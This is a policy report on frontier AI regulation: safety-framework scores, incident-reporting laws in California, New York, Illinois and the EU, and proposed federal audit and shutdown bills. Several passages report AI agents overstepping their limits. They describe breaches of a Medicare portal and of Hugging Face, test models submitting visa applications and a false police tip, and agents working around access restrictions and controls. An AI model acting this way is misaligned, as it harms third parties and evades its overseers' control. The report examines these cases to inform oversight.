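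The researchers assessed twelve frameworks that companies published after the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. They scored each one against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. For each of the 780 scores, they recorded the relevant quotations, their reasoning and a suggestion for improvement.

Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A hypothetical company that adopted the best practice found at any of the twelve companies on each criterion would score 54%, a figure called the "peer ceiling".

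| Area | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |

The low governance scores are the hardest for companies to excuse. The median company scored zero on having a dedicated risk officer, and seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit, although neither measure requires a scientific breakthrough. Even the highest score for risk analysis was low, but that is easier to understand because, as the researchers suggest, some of the necessary methods may not exist yet.

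Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Frameworks often used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Most companies also scored close to zero on looking for kinds of risk they had not already considered. For loss of control of a model, companies typically described research directions instead of the safeguards the study assessed.

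The percentages measure what companies wrote down, and a company may do more or less than it writes. The study checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, so a well-documented but ineffective safeguard could score well. Scoring also involved subjective judgement. The benchmark comes from earlier work led by Siméon Campos, who co-wrote the study. The researchers accept that comparing a young industry with nuclear power was likely to produce low numbers. I would not put much weight on the difference between, say, 15% and 20%. The findings about missing risk officers and undefined thresholds are more solid, because anyone can check them in the documents.

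### Whether companies should write their own standards

The main objection to this kind of law is that companies write the standards the state then holds them to. In SaferAI's study, most of the frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions like pausing development. This wording matters in court because a company that promises only to consider a pause has not broken its framework if it briefly considers one and continues development. Several companies also measured their risk relative to competitors, so they could all lower their standards together without breaking a promise.

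The study found that some commitments had already weakened without clear justification. California's penalties can't explain this, because they had not yet taken effect. But penalties could weaken commitments further, because they give a company's lawyers a reason to remove any promise specific enough to break.

Companies have influenced the laws as well as the frameworks. According to CSIS, Anthropic published a proposed transparency framework to inform the bills that states were debating at the time. The stricter bills failed, and the ones that passed resemble what the industry was already doing. A California State Assembly committee analysis described SB 53 as taking "a very light-touch approach". CSIS cautions that a company can prefer flexible rules without wanting to do less about safety.

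Supporters respond with the principle of "trust but verify", which Bommasani and colleagues proposed. Under this principle, companies design the precautions because they have much of the expertise, and public bodies check their claims. AEI argues that mandated transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can. A detailed testing standard from 2024 would probably be a poor guide to testing the models of 2026.

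Publication makes some checking possible. SaferAI could compare the twelve companies only because their frameworks were public, and when one company makes a specific commitment, its competitors find it harder to call the same commitment impractical. SB 53 also addresses a problem raised in the study, that outsiders had struggled to tell sensible revisions from weakened promises. Large developers must now publish a justification for every material change.

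But California relies more on developers' own disclosures than on checking them. SB 53 gives the state no routine right to see unredacted frameworks, and no power to test a model or reject a framework for being too vague. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, who defend the approach, say that California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. One member of the writing group has since joined the state's Office of Emergency Services and another has joined Anthropic, which may indicate the group's sympathies.

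The objection is stronger against California than against the EU, where the AI Office can read the full documents and test the models if it has enough staff. New York could close part of the gap without a new statute. From January 2027, its office can use its rulemaking power to request the frameworks themselves and more information about how companies apply them. The phrase "in detail" also gives it a basis for objecting to a framework that commits a company to very little.

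## Reporting incidents to governments

Incident reports inform authorities of things that have already gone wrong, whereas safety frameworks and model reports describe risks a developer foresees. California and the EU's Code of Practice already call for incident reports, and New York and Illinois will require them from January 2027. But the states define a reportable incident so narrowly that their rules would probably not have covered the cases that most alarmed governments in 2026, including an OpenAI agent's breach of an Australian health portal and 20 visa applications from an Anthropic test model.

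### Which incidents count

The California Legislature calls a reportable incident a "critical safety incident" and limits it to four events:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or alters or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
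- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke this behaviour do not count.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* use the same definition.

Only the deception category can apply before anyone is harmed. If foreign spies copied the weights of a leading model and nobody was injured, the developer would not have to tell California, even though the thieves could misuse the model for years. The omission may be deliberate, because SB 53's whistleblower protections use a wider definition that also counts tampering with or stealing weights if it leads to property damage. The act also does not make clear whether the catastrophe category covers an attack that killed three people but could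 have killed hundreds, well above the act's threshold for catastrophic risk.

The deception category is also hard to apply. In July 2026 OpenAI said that its agents had bypassed internal controls, reached the open internet and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, an AI startup (Merken and Scarcella, 2026, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*). Getting past the developer's controls is part of the definition, but the incident would not qualify if the agents found an unguarded route out without misleading OpenAI. The developer makes this judgement first, and it has an interest in finding that the incident does not qualify.

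The EU's Code covers much more. Kodama and Chen list serious disruption to critical infrastructure, serious cybersecurity breaches (including stolen model weights), the death of even one person, and serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. But the list has no category for deception, so a developer that caught its model deceiving it before any harm occurred might have to report to California but not to the EU.

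### Deadlines, recipients and follow-up

Governor Hochul had proposed that New York give companies 15 days to report incidents, the same deadline as California's, and require reports only for incidents that had definitely happened. Legislators negotiated the deadline down to 72 hours and added incidents that a company reasonably believes have occurred, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025).

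When the reporting period begins can matter more than how many days it lasts. Suppose a model escapes its developer's control and someone is injured. On 1 March engineers see logs that strongly suggest the model was responsible, and on 20 March they confirm it. In New York and Illinois, the report would be due by 4 March. In California, the developer could argue that it discovered the incident only on 20 March, which would give it until 4 April.

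| | California | New York | Illinois | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 | August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |
| Trigger | The four events above | Same | Same | Serious harm or a serious cybersecurity breach |
| Clock starts when the developer | discovers the incident | determines that it happened, or has enough facts for a reasonable belief | has enough facts for a reasonable belief | becomes aware of its model's involvement |
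| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | Same | Same | No separate deadline |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and the attorney general | AI Office |
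| Follow-up | Optional amended report | Same | Same | Updates at least every four weeks, final report within 60 days of resolution |
| Confidentiality | Exempt from public records requests | Same | Same | Covered by the AI Act's confidentiality rules |
| First annual summary by officials | January 2027 | January 2028 | January 2029 | None required by the Code |

The New York terms are from the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026). Levi and colleagues give the Illinois deadlines and recipients as enacted. The Illinois entries on follow-up, confidentiality and the annual summary are from the Illinois General Assembly's text of the version the state senate passed.

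The 24-hour rule applies only to an event that already qualifies as a critical safety incident. A developer that sees a danger to life before anyone is hurt may therefore have no duty to report it, unless the model has also deceived the developer.

A report to one of the states can be very short. It gives the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened and, in California and New York, whether it involved internal use. The EU expects an analysis of the root cause, the chain of events and the corrective measures. California's office must review each report and may pass it to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. The reporting rules don't let the office order the developer to fix the problem. None of the three states requires the developer to notify the people or organisations harmed by the model.

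All these deadlines depend on what the developer knows, and Anthropic's investigations show that a developer may have to search for incidents to learn of them. In July 2026 the company disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. It had found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests. Transcripts that the scan had missed turned up in August and revealed a fourth incident, which had happened in January. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

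The state laws do not require developers to search for incidents, so a developer that never searched would have had nothing to report and no reporting deadline. But if a large developer's safety framework specifically promised to check transcripts, the state could enforce that promise.

### OpenAI's agent in the Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not hear about it until September. Information Age (2026) reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The case helped prompt Australia's plans for legislation.

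California's law was in force at the time, but its definition of a reportable incident almost certainly doesn't cover the breach. The agent got into somebody else's database, not OpenAI's model weights. The effects were minor, far below the threshold for a catastrophe. The law counts loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, though the term fairly describes an agent breaking into a government portal. Deception counts only if it is aimed at the developer, so the breach might qualify if the agent had also hidden its actions from OpenAI in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The result would be the same under the New York and Illinois laws in 2027, because they use the same definition.

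The EU's Code is more likely to cover the incident, as a serious cybersecurity breach. Whether it counts as serious would be debatable, because its effects were minor, and it is unclear whether the duty to report extends to a breach that happened entirely in Australia. The Code would be even less likely to apply if the agent ran on a model that OpenAI had not yet released, since the EU's rules may not cover models still in development.

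The deadline would have depended on when OpenAI learned of the breach. If it knew by 30 June and the definitions had applied, the EU report would have been due by 5 July and California's by 15 July. A 72-hour rule like New York's would have required a report by 3 July. If OpenAI discovered the breach only in September, it could have complied with all three rules and still told officials three months after the breach happened.

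Even a timely report would not have gone to Australia. California's list of bodies that may receive a copy includes no foreign governments. New York's office may choose to share reports with "other governmental entities", which might include foreign governments. The Australian complaint was that the portal's owner was not told, and the American state laws were not designed to solve that problem.

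Older American disclosure rules would probably not have helped either. Merken and Scarcella explain that public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. All 50 states also have laws on breaches of personal data. These rules protect investors and people whose data leaks, so alarming behaviour by a model may not trigger either kind. Merken and Scarcella say the biggest gap is behaviour that a company discovers in testing, before it has caused a data breach or harmed investors or consumers.

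### Anthropic's disclosures of October 2026

On 8 October 2026, Anthropic told the US State Department that one of its test models had submitted 20 applications for non-immigrant visas through the department's public website, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them, and an official said nobody had hacked or compromised its systems (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*).

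The next day, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which groups these and other cases into four kinds of behaviour. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on its web access. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic did not name the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. It described the real-world impact as minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

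One of the forms belonged to the Philadelphia police. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip through it about an unsolved murder, and the tip ended up in spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the false tip "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

Neither the visa applications nor the police tip fits any of the states' four reportable events. They injured nobody and involved no stolen weights, and a false form deceives the agency that receives it, not the developer. The law also may not cover the model involved in the police tip. Haiku is Anthropic's line of smaller, cheaper models, so this one's training may have used fewer than 10^26 operations. California encourages reports on such models but does not require them.

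Both cases would probably fall outside the EU's Code too. Submitting a public form barely counts as a cybersecurity breach, and neither the visa applications nor the tip seems to have caused serious harm. The tip might have qualified if police had arrested someone because of it, since the Code covers serious harm to fundamental rights. Anthropic's server case is closer to a reportable breach, although the company considered all these cases much less severe than the ones it disclosed in July and September.

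Anthropic told the White House that its discovery of the incidents was in late September. Counting from 30 September, the latest possible date, its disclosures would have missed a 72-hour deadline but met California's 15-day deadline. The dates below show when a report would have been due if the definition had covered the case and, for New York and Illinois, if the laws had already been in force.

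| Case | Assumed discovery | California | New York and Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | 30 June | Not covered; 15 July | Not covered; 3 July | Possibly covered; 5 July |
| Visa applications | 30 September | Not covered; 15 October | Not covered; 3 October | Probably not covered; 15 October |
| False police tip | 30 September | Not covered; 15 October | Not covered; 3 October | Probably not covered; 15 October |
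| Commands run on a server | 30 September | Apparently not covered; 15 October | Apparently not covered; 3 October | Possibly covered; 5 October |

Shorter deadlines would have changed little, because the definition excluded these cases from the state systems. In the Philadelphia case, most of the delay also seems to have come before Anthropic noticed anything.

### The White House demand of 9 October

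The administration responded the day Anthropic published its account. The Super Intelligence Force (SI Force), a White House task force on frontier AI, said that notification and remediation were "not optional" and applied to all AI companies. It called them "a critical national security obligation".

The demand covers much of what the state laws leave out. The SI Force wanted companies to immediately report incidents involving their models, cooperate with federal and state law enforcement, repair the damage and put safeguards in place. It told Anthropic to be fully open with the affected organisations and the public, and to help any Americans who had been harmed.

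The SI Force cited no statute or regulation. It did not define an incident, set a deadline more precise than "immediately" or name an office to receive the reports. Curi and colleagues noted that it also left the penalties and means of enforcement unclear. The nearest thing to a legal basis in its statement is a memorandum of understanding with the leading AI companies. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), President Trump had described the accord that AI leaders signed in September as "morally binding", even though compliance is supposed to be compulsory.

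This makes the reporting "mandate" a government demand without a clear legal basis. Companies may well comply anyway, because the Commerce Department's order to Anthropic in June gave developers good reason to worry about what else the administration might do. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, called the directive a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over AI companies.

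The task force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted a charter, which started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle the technology. Counted from that day, the period ends on 12 February 2027. Members commissioned a report on AI risks from the president's science advisers but did not discuss new laws or rules. The White House declared the reporting duty before it had built a system for carrying it out. Stan reported that Emil Michael, a Pentagon undersecretary and one of the task force's leaders, would build that system, which companies would use to give early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards) and other issues.

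State law could make voluntary federal reporting guidance enforceable. California's emergency office may accept a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of its own reporting rules if the federal standard is at least roughly as strict and is meant to address catastrophic risk. A developer that chose to follow the federal standard and then broke it would be violating California law. New York has a similar provision but also requires developers to send its office copies of their federal reports. The October statement is too vague to serve as a standard, but written guidance for Michael's system might qualify.

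Congress could also create a reporting duty directly. Merken and Scarcella describe a bill that would require companies to report dangerous behaviour such as attempts to evade human oversight. Its sponsor called it a "catch-it-early and sound-the-alarm bill". It would cover some behaviour that the state definitions leave out, but it currently imposes no obligations.

### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

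Andrew Ferguson, one of the SI Force's leaders, also chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can compel companies to hand over evidence. In mid-October the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, in an inquiry it began that summer. It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, 2026, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands (Axios, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

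These demands have a stronger legal basis than the White House statement. The FTC has long had the power to investigate unfair or deceptive business practices. A subpoena is legally binding, though a company can challenge it in court.

The FTC also doesn't need to show that a model caused harm. It could allege deception if a company advertised that its agents always run in isolated environments while internal messages showed that staff knew the agents could reach the internet. Its investigators can ask for records of near misses that a company never had to report to California.

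But an investigation is a poor substitute for a reporting duty in keeping governments informed. It starts when the agency decides to look, often long after the event, and covers only the companies the agency chooses. The public may learn little unless the case ends in a complaint or settlement. An investigation could also make companies less open, because the FTC can test a detailed public claim about safety much more easily than a vague one. Anthropic has said that the inquiry could bring significant costs and force it to change how it designs its models.

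### Too few reports or too many

A narrow definition of an incident leaves officials without warning of growing problems, while a broad one can produce more reports than they have time to read. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues say California still has to decide, among other things, how to triage information about incidents.

A rule that required a report whenever a test model might have reached the internet would have produced millions of reports from Anthropic alone. In the company's search of 481 million transcripts, an automated first pass flagged 9.2 million, about 2%, for closer review because they showed signs of internet access. A second pass, which used Claude to read the flagged transcripts, found only the four incidents the company already knew about.

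The White House demand is more likely than the state laws to cause over-reporting. "Incidents involving their models" could include almost anything, and users try to jailbreak popular models all the time. The SI Force has threatened companies that report late but said nothing about those that report too much, so a cautious lawyer would advise sending everything. A 72-hour deadline can also lead developers to submit reports that are mostly guesswork, although New York and Illinois let them amend their reports later.

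For the state laws, under-reporting looks like a far more serious problem than over-reporting. By mid-October OpenAI alone had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). A state office that received all 19 could read them in an afternoon. Most of the public evidence about such behaviour has come from companies that chose to publish it, and a company that sees rivals punished for publishing may decide not to disclose its own cases. US banks also reported little until regulators began to impose penalties.

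Two duties would probably work better than one broad definition. Developers could report serious harm, stolen weights and break-ins to other people's systems within days, and tell the affected organisation at the same time. They could record less serious cases, such as the visa applications, in a log that they send to officials every quarter. New York's office might be able to require such a log under its rulemaking power, but California would probably need to amend its law.

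California's first annual summary of reported incidents is due on 1 January 2027. The summary may include only anonymised and aggregated information, and because the law covers so few developers, officials may have to leave out most of the useful detail. If the summary shows no incidents for 2026, that will be more because of how the law defines an incident than because of how the models behaved.

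## Outside audits and government review before release

Frameworks and incident reports are only as reliable as the companies that write them. An outside audit lets someone else check them, and a government review before release lets officials examine a model while they could still hold it back. American law requires very little of either. Of the three state laws, only Illinois's requires large developers to hire an auditor, starting in 2028. At the federal level, companies have promised audits and reviews, but Congress has passed no law requiring them. The bills before it differ most on how the government could stop a release.

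### What an auditor needs

An auditor can check whether a company follows its own safety framework, or judge whether the framework would keep the risk low enough if followed. Under the original July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), an ordinary auditor would check compliance every year. For the biggest companies, a federally licensed verifier would also judge whether the precautions were good enough. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, which supports an earlier version of the bill, compares the verifier's job to a crash test.

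An outside tester with only a customer account can see that a model refuses to help with a weapon, but not whether it could help someone who got around the refusal. To find that out, the tester needs a version with the safeguards turned off.

Internal documents can reveal problems that no test of the model would. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored staff's security concerns months before its agents broke into Hugging Face. In company emails, executives called for faster testing, which then went ahead without proper security checks.

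Auditors also need time and computing power, because rare behaviour takes a lot of testing to find. If a model misbehaves with probability p on each independent run, the chance of seeing nothing wrong in n runs is (1 − p)^n. For a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once, an auditor needs about this many runs:

n ≈ 3 / p

For behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 runs, that means 3,000 runs, which is cheap if each one is a short question. If the rate is one in a million, the number rises to 3 million, and few outside organisations could pay for that many hour-long agent runs.

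Reading old transcripts has the same difficulty. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts and found four serious incidents, all of which the company already knew about. If each incident had appeared in a single transcript, an auditor reading a random sample would have needed about 254 million transcripts for a 95% chance of finding even one. So in practice auditors would have to use the company's own search tools and test whether those tools miss incidents.

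The FRONTIER Act would give compliance auditors access to the records, staff and systems they reasonably need, including unredacted documents. The company could forbid copying or require auditors to read sensitive material on its premises. It could not hire an auditor if either had a financial interest in the other, or make payment depend on the result. A licensed verifier's report would also have to describe any important limits on the verifier's access, since a finding of no problems means much less if the company withheld access to half its systems.

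### The voluntary federal steps

Review before release under Executive Order 14409 is voluntary, and the administration has not published the framework it agreed on with leading companies in August. Outsiders therefore can't tell how long a review should take, what counts as failing, or what happens to a model that fails.

The review may not be fully optional in practice. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) wrote in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. After the June order against Anthropic, any company that skipped the review would have reason to worry. The review has no published standard, so a company can't know in advance whether its model will pass, and it has no obvious way to appeal.

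On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" after meeting President Trump. They promised to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether a model does what its developer intends) and to give staff enough authority to stop models from hacking into other systems. They also promised outside evaluations and an independent board committee to review progress. The White House announced no means of enforcement.

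Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called the accord a start. Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the SI Force, which Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the dates they agreed:

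| What each company promised | Due by |
|---|---|
| A safety monitoring team made up of its own staff | 31 December 2026 |
| An outside auditor under contract | 31 December 2026 |
| An announced plan, with dates, for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Minimum company standards for these controls | 31 January 2027 |
| A compliance review by independent board members (a goal only) | 31 January 2027 |

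These promises remain voluntary, and Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract. The standards due in January are internal, and the companies only "aim" to hold the board meetings. Amazon and Microsoft, which both develop their own models, have not signed.

Existing law could make developers' audit promises partly enforceable. If a large developer includes audit plans in its safety framework and then fails to follow them, California can seek a penalty. The Federal Trade Commission could treat a false public claim about an audit as deceptive. Neither option would help much if a company hired a weak auditor and described the arrangement honestly.

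### How the FRONTIER Act would work

The FRONTIER Act began as part of the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released in June. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the 269-page draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). In July the two sponsors and four colleagues introduced a separate bill on frontier models.

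The July bill uses the states' threshold of 10^26 operations but classifies developers by spending as well as revenue. A developer is large if, over the previous 36 months, it and its affiliates had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It is very large if it had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion. A startup that has raised billions and has $100 million in sales is not large in California but could be under this bill.

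Several of the disclosure rules are stricter than the states':

- The Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, where California only asks developers to describe their approach.
- Developers would send the department unredacted copies of whatever they published with redactions.
- Catastrophic risk would include help with developing cyber weapons, which California's definition leaves out.
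- Developers would have 72 hours to report stolen weights or loss of control of a frontier model, even if nobody was hurt.

The last rule might have covered the OpenAI agent's breach of the Medicare portal, although the bill does not define loss of control.

Only very large developers would need a licensed verifier. The verifier would report to the department and the company at the same time, at least every six months, which would make it harder for the company to hide a bad finding. The company would have 14 days to explain how it would fix any problems, and the verifier would have another seven to say whether the fixes were adequate. The department could order an extra assessment at any time, for instance after a serious incident.

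The department would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had approved lacked adequate protection, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. But the bill would protect verifiers from lawsuits over a catastrophe, except for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct. That protection might persuade more organisations to enter a market that barely exists yet, but it also removes one of the usual reasons for an auditor to be careful.

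The standard that verifiers would apply is a bigger problem. Under the bill, precautions are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Suppose a model has a one in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected loss is $1 billion, so on a simple reading the model would pass if its expected benefits were worth $2 billion. Most people would probably not accept that chance of disaster, and a verifier could rarely estimate the probability well enough to make the comparison. Under the June draft, CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, would instead have decided what was acceptable, with help from security agencies and outside experts.

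### Stopping a dangerous model

Under the FRONTIER Act, a licensed verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Commerce Secretary, who could then suspend or restrict the model by emergency order. Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes two kinds of order. A provisional order would require only a preliminary determination and last 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new finding.

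If a verifier reached its conclusion on 1 March, it would have to tell the Secretary by 4 March. A provisional order served on 5 March would take effect immediately and last until 19 April. A final order issued on 19 April would last until 18 July. The company could ask for a fast hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day.

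The bill would also make this the only way for any federal body to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Officials would have to explain such a restriction in a way they did not explain the June order to Anthropic. They might still use export controls if they gave a different reason.

Anthropic has proposed a much weaker power to block models. In October, Politico published a draft bill that the company had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court to block a model and make its own case, separate from any evaluator's findings. The court would not defer to the department or the evaluators, and it would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public.

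Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, objected that the court would have no matching instruction to consider the harm from leaving the model available. Charlie Bullock of LawAI criticised the draft for letting evaluators certify themselves, which would lead them to compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The draft would never allow the department to set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model.

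There is a reasonable case for involving a judge, especially after the June order, but the FRONTIER Act also gives developers a hearing and judicial review. The main difference is whether the model stays available during the dispute. If a catastrophe really is imminent, stopping the model first and arguing afterwards makes more sense, with a short time limit on the order.

Hashim thought the draft improved on FRONTIER in some areas, including company security and the risks from automated AI research. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said its language on overriding state laws was "not precise enough" and would change. He suggested that future proposals would deal with some of the other complaints.

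### The stronger bills of November and December

Trahan outlined a revised FRONTIER Act on 19 November. According to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the revision adds recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own more capable successors, as a category of catastrophic risk. Obernolte, who introduced the original, has not formally joined the new version.

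The SAFE AI Act, sponsored by Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, would involve the government more directly. Their November outline, released with Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), included safety frameworks, incident reporting and civil penalties. The discussion draft that followed would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before release and before internal use. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties.

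The draft would also let CAISI limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities, or how much goes into developing them, and require meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. It would require developers to get a licence before releasing an advanced model. A model would therefore stay off the market if officials did nothing, whereas it would go on sale if they had only a power to block releases and didn't use it. Licensing is safer if officials are slow to notice a danger, but it would also delay harmless models if the regulator had too few staff.

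| Proposal | Who tests | How officials could stop a model | State frontier laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft, June | Verifiers licensed by CAISI | A state or federal attorney general asks a court | Overrides them for three years |
| FRONTIER Act, July | Verifiers licensed by the Commerce Department | Commerce Secretary issues an emergency order | Overrides them |
| Anthropic's draft, October | Evaluators that certify themselves | Commerce Department petitions a court | Overrides them |
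| Revised FRONTIER Act, November | Independent verifiers | Government can block dangerous models | Keeps stronger ones |
| SAFE AI Act draft, December | Government evaluators inside companies | Commerce Secretary blocks release or issues an emergency halt | Keeps stronger ones |
| MONITOR Act, December | Independent verifiers | Developer needs approval before release | Keeps stronger ones |

Other bills are narrower. One is the reporting bill that Merken and Scarcella describe. Another, from Rep. Ted Lieu, would require the largest developers to be able to shut down their systems and to keep forensic records of failures. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, which Rep. Whitesides supports, would have CAISI track how far AI systems can carry out AI research on their own. A July bill from Sen. Schiff (2026) would let companies coordinate to delay or limit high-risk models if they gave written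 notice first.

### How soon the duties would start

All the main bills may take effect slowly compared with the pace of the technology. If the original FRONTIER Act had become law on 1 February 2027, the Commerce Department's rules would have been due by 31 July, and large developers would have needed safety frameworks and compliance auditors by 1 February 2028. The verification duty would have started a year after the department licensed the first verifier able to take a client. If the department had licensed that verifier on 1 November 2027, very large developers would have had until 1 November 2028 to hire a verifier.

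The SAFE draft would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take effect only after 18 months. Hashim and colleagues call this the draft's biggest problem. If the draft became law on the assumed date, routine testing by government evaluators would begin in August 2028.

Some delay is unavoidable if the government has to hire people who can test frontier models. But the December accord shows that companies can agree to hire auditors within weeks. Congress could require an audit early, using auditors' existing methods, and add detailed standards later.

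### Overriding state laws

According to CSIS, the administration has tried to limit state regulation of AI since at least December 2025, when Trump signed an order on a national policy framework. Supporters of a federal override say companies should not have to follow many different sets of rules. Londono (2026), writing for the Cato Institute in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell’s Frontier AI Framework*, argues that such a patchwork is costly, confusing and self-defeating.

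OpenAI has proposed what it calls "reverse federalism". Its June blueprint would write the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law and prevent states from adding their own, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). It would also strengthen CAISI.

The patchwork argument is weak now because the three state laws are almost the same, but it could soon become stronger. On 18 November, California released a report commissioned by Governor Newsom that recommended giving the state power to cap recursive self-improvement and order emergency shutdowns. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised that, starting in January, he would work with the legislature on the recommendations. Conflicting shutdown orders from two states would be much harder for a developer to handle than two laws requiring nearly identical documents.

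The original FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from imposing their own transparency, audit and incident reporting duties on frontier developers. States could still have applied general laws, protected children and regulated the businesses that use AI. Their attorneys general could have chosen to receive federal reports and sue developers that broke the federal rules.

Even so, an override could have left gaps. It targeted laws including Illinois's, which has an audit requirement. If it had taken effect immediately, developers could have gone a year with no duty under American law to publish a safety framework.

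Nat Purser of AVERI, another critic of Anthropic's draft, argued that a federal law that overrides state safety laws should at least be able to evolve. The same objection applies to OpenAI's plan if Congress copies the state laws and freezes them. Representative Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, also opposes an override and called it a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

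By December the politics had shifted, and none of the three newest bills would override stronger state laws. Jacobs described the SAFE proposal as "a floor – not a ceiling". This seems the better arrangement while the federal rules are untested, because California could still correct a mistake made in Washington. The drawback is that companies would have to follow the strictest state's rules.

### Who would gain from federal rules

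In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for more than the company's leaked draft had offered. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation on risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, speed limits on self-improvement, and the overall pace of frontier development. Under the plan, the government could block risky training, and developers would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a full pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

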